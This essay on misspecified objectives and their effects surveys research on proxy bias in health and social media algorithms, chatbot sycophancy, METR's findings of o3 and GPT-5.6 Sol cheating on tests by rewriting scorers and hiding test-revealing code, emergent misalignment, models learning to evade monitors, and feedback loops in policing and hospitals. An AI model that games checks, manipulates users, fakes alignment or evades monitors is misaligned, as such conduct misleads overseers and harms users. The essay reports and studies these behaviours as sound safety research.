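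Nearly all these results come from gridworlds, which are simulations about as complex as a small board game. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used much larger random environments and found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed *λ* with one that adjusts while the system runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This would help a designer whose robot moves to a new room. But the guarantee doesn't limit how bad each violation is, a weakness shared by the statistical guarantees that Marino and Tamburrini examined.

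### Health costs in place of health needs

Proxies also do harm in software that only makes predictions and takes no actions itself. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the program's inputs, objective and scores, together with the patients' later health records.

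The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. Black patients at that score were sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

The program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Sicker people do tend to cost more, but because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill. Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They went to hospital and to emergency departments more often and had fewer outpatient visits. If the program had selected patients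 without this disparity, the Black share of those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even a program that forecast every patient's costs perfectly would have ranked a sick patient with poor access to care below a healthier one with good access. The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed this problem, because they compare forecast costs with actual costs.

The remedy was to change what the program predicted. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

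### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies want to show people posts they value, but value is hard to observe, so the companies' programs predict clicks, replies and time spent looking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The chronological list served as a baseline that reflected participants' own choices, since they had chosen whom to follow.

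The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier by 0.47. After reading them, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. When the researchers built a third list from the tweets that participants said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. However, that list may also have favoured views that participants already held, so stated preferences are an imperfect proxy too.

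Russell made a much stronger claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writing that social media algorithms learn to win clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. The Twitter experiment supports the part of this claim about the proxy. But it measured how people felt just after reading roughly twenty tweets, so it cannot show whether the algorithm changed what they wanted or how they voted.

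Chatbot developers have run into the problem more recently. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. The company explained in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and went ahead. In Merton's terms, this was error more than unavoidable ignorance, since researchers had been publishing on flattery in chatbots for years.

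In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one conversation, a chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else.

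Suppose that manipulation raises the rating by *g* with the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by *l* with everyone else. A model that treats all users alike gains from manipulation only if 0.02*g* is more than 0.98*l*, so *g* has to be over 49 times as large as *l*, whereas a model that can tell the two groups apart gains whenever *g* is above zero. The ability to adapt to each user therefore increases the rating a model can gain from manipulation. It also makes the harm harder to find, since a tester who samples conversations at random will mostly see good behaviour. However, the experiment used simulated users and does not show how often a commercial chatbot would learn to do this from real people, whose ratings form only one part of its training.

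### Models that cheat on tests

The most direct evidence of reward hacking in leading models comes from programming tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focused on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the mechanism the timer needed to work properly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

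METR's tests give the model no reward. METR took the cheating as a sign that similar tricks had earned o3 rewards in training and that the habit had carried over. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On one of the research tasks, o3 cheated in every run. The true figures may be higher, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other had found.

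Older examples of reward hacking looked like misunderstandings, since a program that plays a boat-racing game, for example, does not understand the purpose of a race. This explanation fits o3 less well. After o3 planned one cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently claimed that its cheating was what the user wanted. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even when the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thought the model might have recognised the scenario as artificial. Human testers had money at stake on their scores, and METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a comparable way.

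By June 2026 cheating had become frequent enough to interfere with measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

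| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

A small example shows how the same results can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and a day is beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and a day is within its horizon. If the cheating runs are left out, it has solved three of six, or 50%, and its horizon is exactly a day.

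None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the most generous rule gives it nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

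In 2025 METR called the cheating it saw fairly benign, because the model described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Later experiments showed how learned cheating can spread to other conduct, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Will better objectives or better models solve the problem?

One objection is that these are ordinary design errors, which competent developers will correct. The health program supports this objection, because once the researchers had identified what the objective left out, they and the manufacturer removed most of the bias without any new theory. OpenAI also withdrew its update within days.

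But in both cases the correction came after release, once someone had noticed the omission. With the health program, this took outside researchers with unusual access to the data. Krakovna and colleagues made the same point about robots: a designer who patches the reward after each mistake gains no protection against side effects nobody has yet foreseen or observed. Amodei and colleagues also argued that bad objectives do not merely reflect incompetent designers, because the same causes, such as imperfect sensors, recur in very different systems. Better specification reduces the harm from known omissions, but how far a developer can rely on it depends on whether the remaining mistakes are reversible. Retraining a flattering chatbot, for example, does not undo the advice it has already given.

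The other objection is that more capable models will understand what people mean. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued a version of this about superintelligent machines: a program clever enough to subvert human society for its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand them perfectly well and still ignore them, because its objective does not include them.

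The evidence from o3 supports Russell, since the model carried out its plan even though it could describe that plan as against the user's wishes. His argument is weaker as a description of chatbots in general because it assumes a machine that pursues one fixed objective. Developers train modern models on many signals, including some that reward them for following the user's intentions. A present-day language model controlling the delivery robot would have learned that people do not want their vases broken, and it might well go round the table even without a penalty for breaking them. METR acknowledged that more of this training, in more varied situations, might be enough to stop models from cheating on automatically scored tasks.

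Greater capability should remove failures that come from not understanding the task. It may not remove failures that training has rewarded, and it gives a model more ways to find flaws in its objective. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more capable than o3, yet it cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. This comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models were also trained differently, and METR believes the wording of the tasks also affects how often models cheat.

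Developers could punish a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but the proxy may then become "does not get caught". METR cited experiments in which models under strong pressure of this kind learned to evade the monitor, and Williams's group found that filtering out bad answers during training sometimes produced subtler manipulation. METR suggested using the monitor to find the loophole and then repairing the scoring function, which takes more work but does not teach the model to hide its cheating. The possibility of evasion also makes a fall in detected cheating hard to interpret. METR wrote in 2026 that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

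## Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

The health program and o3 went wrong on tasks their developers had trained them to do. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on tasks absent from the new training data, because the model uses many of the same parameters for both kinds of task.

### Shared parameters

When the raffle organiser's click lowered the spam filter's weight for *invoice*, it changed how the filter treated every later message containing that word. A large language model uses largely the same parameters to write code, give medical advice and make small talk, so training it on one of these tasks can change its behaviour much more widely.

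Suppose a model's probability of giving a harmful answer depends on a score, through the same formula as the filter's. For programming questions the score is −6 + *g* + *c*, where *g* is a general weight that counts in every field and *c* counts only for code. For medical questions it is −6 + *g* + *m*. All three weights start at zero, so the model answers harmfully 0.25% of the time in either field. Someone then fine-tunes it on harmful code. Each example raises *g* and *c* by the same amount, because both add equally to the score. Once both reach 4, the model writes harmful code 88% of the time. It also gives harmful answers to 12% of medical questions, although the training data contained no medicine.

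Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts.

### A model trained on insecure code

The best-known case is "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), by Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group was studying how well models can describe themselves. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unlabelled security flaw. When asked, the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40 out of 100, and the researchers decided to investigate further.

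They first asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused. Then they tried harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. Some of the answers recommended dangerous activities, praised Nazis or held that AI should enslave humans. To isolate the cause, the group trained comparison models, two of which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes:

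| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to selected questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20% |
| Secure code in reply to the same requests | None |
| The same insecure code, requested for educational purposes | None |

On a larger set of questions, the rate for the insecure-code model was 5.9%. The last row is the most informative because that model's training replies were identical to those in the second row. The change therefore depended on whether the flawed code came as a hidden trap or as something the user wanted, and not on the flawed code alone.

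The amount of data and the size of the model mattered too. The Decoder reports that 500 different examples had little effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. The news site Pulzo reports a misalignment rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 in *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding", and there is better evidence than his word that specialists did not expect it. Before publication, the group described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking them before they knew the results guards against hindsight, since people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted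 it.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* that researchers already knew fine-tuning could make a model behave dangerously. The new finding, he said, was that training a model to write bad code would also make its responses murderous and homophobic.

### The persona explanation

According to the leading explanation, language models learn to imitate all the kinds of speaker in the text they are first trained on, including villains. Later training on insecure code reinforces whatever makes the model more likely to write such code, which includes a malicious character. That character also gives malicious advice on unrelated subjects, such as husbands and boredom. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so training is much less likely to strengthen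 the malicious character.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, added each to the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned, and narrowed the list to the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest of all responded to speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.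 Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour, which shows that the feature influences the behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

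The explanation is still incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the general theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be, and Betley's model answered most questions normally. The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the original parameters stay frozen, could strengthen the persona. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, moved the model away from the persona regardless of the training data.

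Developers also cannot assume that steering a model away from the persona is safe. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a low-rank experiment in which deleting the persona direction throughout training cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction left it at 4.4%. In another experiment, with full fine-tuning, steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Deletion sets the persona's activity to zero, whereas steering can drive it far below zero, where its effects are unknown.

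### How much a little retraining repairs

In its simplest form, the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, though that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The small model above would behave similarly, since training it on good medical answers would return *g* to zero but leave *c* at 4, so harmful code would fall only to 12%.

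However, a model that does well on the standard questions may still be misaligned in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that seemed aligned and asked them questions that resembled their harmful training data in topic or format. Some of the models had been trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt resembled a programming task. Another model had been trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes. It answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

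Retraining afterwards worked better. After 10,000 good examples, the rate of misaligned answers on prompts that resembled code was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts but still low. The control with educational requests looks weaker than it did in 2025. GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question had a similar educational framing, though GPT-4o hardly ever did.

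### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Many companies train models on programming tasks with imperfect tests, where a model can learn to cheat the tests (reward hacking), whereas few would train one on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways to cheat, through its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat and, according to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

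"Inoculation prompting" prevented the wider misbehaviour more reliably than the other remedies that MacDiarmid's group tried. During training, the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer makes it broadly misaligned. The educational request had a similar effect with insecure code. Subsequent training on human feedback was a less complete remedy, and according to Dubiński and colleagues, the model still misbehaved in some contexts afterwards.

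Anthropic's model started with hints about how to cheat, and outsiders cannot inspect its training tasks, so replications matter here. The results are mixed:

- At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used models with public weights. These learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned inconsistently. In one test, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One version of a small model did so 65% of the time, while a second version, which differed only in the random elements of its training, did so 39% of the time. Scores averaged over all the tests were much lower, at most about 15%.
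- Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it deceived users and undermined oversight more than before.
- Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Misalignment rose as cheating set in. Inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

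Learned cheating can therefore spread, but how far depends on the model and the training in ways researchers cannot yet predict. Golechha's group saw no measurable benefit from the remedy, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may struggle to choose an effective prompt in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the remedy's effect.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to endorse this view, even when debating a critic. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated view of a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of how learning that behaviour will change the model.

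### Preferences hidden in numbers

In the experiments described so far, someone who read the training data could have seen flawed code or cheating. Alex Cloud and colleagues removed such visible signs in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way.

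This is possible because different behaviours can depend on the same parameters. Suppose that a model's output on number lists depends on *a* + *b*, that its liking for cats depends on *b* alone, and that *a* and *b* start at zero. Training the teacher to love cats raises its *b* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts with the same values and is trained only to match that output. Training raises *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 1, so *b* ends at 0.5 and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for cats. If the student were built differently, so that its number output depended on *a* and a third parameter, the same training would leave *b* at zero.

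*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition. Let *Δ* be the unit vector pointing from the starting model to the teacher, *ε* the distance between those two models, and *δ* the student's change during training. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by |*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ*·*Δ*). If the step *δ* is small enough, the student moves closer to the teacher whenever *δ* points even partly in the direction of *Δ*. In the example, *δ* is (0.5, 0.5), *Δ* is (0, 1) and *ε* is 1, so the squared distance falls by 0.5.

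Cloud's group found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, which fits this account. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer required a low-rank add-on of suitable size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

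Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) partly disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In a small model, they did find transfer with full fine-tuning, as well as much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A company that trains a new model on the output of an older version of that model therefore faces a greater risk than one that uses a rival's output.

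### What testers had reason to look for

In early 2025, a developer who had fine-tuned a model to write code would have tested its code, and perhaps also whether it still refused dangerous requests. Betley's model would have failed the first test, but it refused to give a napalm recipe. Developers had little reason to ask a coding model unrelated questions, such as what it wished for. The published result gave them a reason, and the test takes little effort. If 5.9% of answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, a sample of 100 will miss the problem only about once in 440 attempts.

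It is less clear how often developers need the test. Röttger expects that emergent misalignment will rarely happen by accident, since fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data almost never caused it. But carelessness may be enough to cause it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong, and a firm that trains a model on unchecked forum posts could plausibly have that much wrong advice in its data.

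Conditional misalignment is harder to find, but it is now a foreseeable kind of problem. The firm that fine-tuned the model knows the training data and can write test questions that resemble it. A customer who receives only the finished model cannot do this. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about two times in three, even with the right questions.

Reading the training data does not reveal subliminal learning, and a questionnaire finds only the traits its author thought of. Developers can instead record which model produced the data and test that model. But measuring a teacher model's bias is not enough to predict how much of it will be passed on. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same bias could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how they had acquired it.

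Looking inside the model may give earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, although they still found no misaligned answers to their test questions. But they had identified the feature using misbehaviour they already knew about. They could later pick it out among the 100 features that rose most on the training data, without using the test questions, but they do not know whether this method would reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

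## Feedback loops with people and with other algorithms

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the training data before training began. Many systems in daily use instead learn from data they helped create. A spam filter, for example, learns from users' corrections, but users seldom correct its decisions about messages it has hidden from them. Even careful tests before release can miss the effects of this feedback, which appear only once people or other programs start to react to the system.

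### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts. The bank's prediction helps to fulfil itself, unlike the self-defeating predictions on Merton's list.

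Machine learning theory usually assumes that all examples come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with *D*(*θ*), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters *θ*. For example, a bank that changes its model charges its customers different rates, so it later collects different data about who defaults.

Suppose that 6% of a bank's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank raises its rate by enough to add 0.4 points to actual defaults. A model trained on old records predicts 6%, and the higher interest rates push defaults up to 8.4%. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 8.4%, and defaults rise to about 9.4%. After a few more rounds, predicted and actual defaults both settle at 10%. The model's prediction is then accurate, but only because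 the bank raises interest rates in response to it.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two models a bank might aim for. In the definitions below, ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the error, or loss, of model *θ* on a case *Z*, and E is the average over cases.

- The performatively stable point *θ*ₛ is the value of *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ). In words, no other model has a smaller average error on the data that this model's own use produces, so retraining changes nothing.
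- The performative optimum *θ*ₒ is the value of *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*). In words, each candidate has to face the data that its own use would produce, and the one with the smallest average error wins.

In the bank's case, the stable model predicts a risk of 10%. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), its average loss is 0.09. A model that predicted no risk would keep interest rates low, so only 6% of borrowers would default and the average loss would be 0.06. This model is the performative optimum, even though its prediction is six points too low. Its loss is lower because fewer defaults leave less uncertainty about who will repay.

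In this example, the optimum also happens to suit the borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, in which a coin's bias depends on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable model gives one outcome a 75% probability, and that outcome occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true frequency to 77%. This overstates the probability, but the model's average loss is lower because the outcome has become more predictable. Low error is therefore not evidence that a model has been good for the people it makes predictions about.

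Retraining reaches a stable point under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* is the least curvature that the loss has around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

In words, people's reactions to a change in the model have to be weak compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For the bank this factor is 0.4, so the gap between the prediction and 10% shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.64. Weak reactions also keep the two kinds of model close together, at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data.

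If reactions to a model's predictions are too strong, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app might predict a jam on a bridge, so drivers avoid the bridge and it stays empty. The app learns from this and predicts a clear road the next day, and everyone drives onto the bridge. Perdomo and colleagues describe an abstract version in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

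Developers can notice a feedback loop when an app swings back and forth, but they may miss it once a model has settled, because its predictions then match what happens. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Patrols that create their own records

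Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police hold 60 crime records from one and 40 from the other. A program sends the daily patrol to the district with more records, where officers find one crime and add it to the file. After 100 days there are 160 records from the first district and 40 from the second, which raises the first district's share from 60% to 80%. After 900 days its share is 96%. Officers find crime in the first district every day, as the program forecast, but they never patrol the second.

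Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this kind of loop using police records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor. The algorithm assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely, somewhat as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey and a simulated population of the city to estimate that drug use was much more evenly spread than the arrests.

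They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. To study feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to its data. The algorithm's estimates of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

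The comparison between groups depends on the drug-use estimates. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum acknowledges the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. The feedback result does not depend on that assumption. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that even representative records would become unrepresentative if officers found additional crime wherever the program sent them. But the 20% figure was assumed rather than measured from what officers do.

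Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crime records from one district and black balls for records from the other. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and returns the ball. If the officers find a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Unlike the program in the example above, this model sometimes sends the patrol to the district with fewer records.

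Even so, it does not learn the true crime rates. With equal crime and a start of 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share of red is a random number that averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%, because the old records permanently influence the estimate. Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result worse. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

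Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use implied that the busier region should receive 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model moved towards sending every patrol there. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier region about 60% of patrols, only a few percentage points too many. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that residents seldom report and police mostly discover on patrol.

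The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If the program sends patrols to one district 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, the police discard 80% of the discoveries in the first district and 20% in the second. With equal crime, the first district then adds records in proportion to 0.8 × 0.2 and the second in proportion to 0.2 × 0.8. These products are equal, so the extra patrols no longer inflate the first district's count. The police can filter the data this way without changing the vendor's software. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts then fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

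The correction assumes that officers find crime in a district in proportion to its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail if this assumption is false. It also needs some patrols in every district. If all patrols went to one district, as in the first example, the police would discard everything they found there and learn nothing about the other.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a randomised trial in Los Angeles to compare patrols that followed a predictive algorithm with patrols that followed human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's method. The trial is evidence against the claim that the algorithm is more biased than the analysts. It is a weaker test of the feedback loop, because analysts often work from the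 same police records and the loop may take longer than a trial to develop.

### Warnings that corrupt a hospital's data

A medical model that helps doctors save patients can distort the data later used to retrain it. Suppose that 40 in 100 intensive-care patients with a certain blood result die, and a model warns doctors whenever it predicts a risk above 30%. The doctors respond with extra treatment, and deaths fall to 20 in 100. When the hospital retrains the model on its latest records, it estimates a risk of only 20% for patients with that blood result and stops giving warnings. If doctors rely on the warnings, the extra treatment stops and deaths return to 40 in 100.

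Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. In every comparison, they set the model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly did not flag. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so doctors would have received more false alarms.

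One model can also distort the data used by another. Preventing kidney injury, for instance, also prevents some deaths. When Vaid's group trained a new model to predict death on records from patients whose doctors had already used a model that predicts kidney injury, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When doctors used both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid discussed this problem in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

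The ranges are wide because hospitals know little in advance about whether doctors will follow a model and how much good this will do. The study also simulated its feedback and covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every case. They mainly advise recording which patients received care influenced by a prediction. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they also recommend having developers simulate planned updates separately at each hospital.

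The same confusion can exist in data collected before anyone installs a model. In an older case, patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors who knew about the asthma had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the low predicted risk and gave these patients less care would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

### Accurate predictions and worse care

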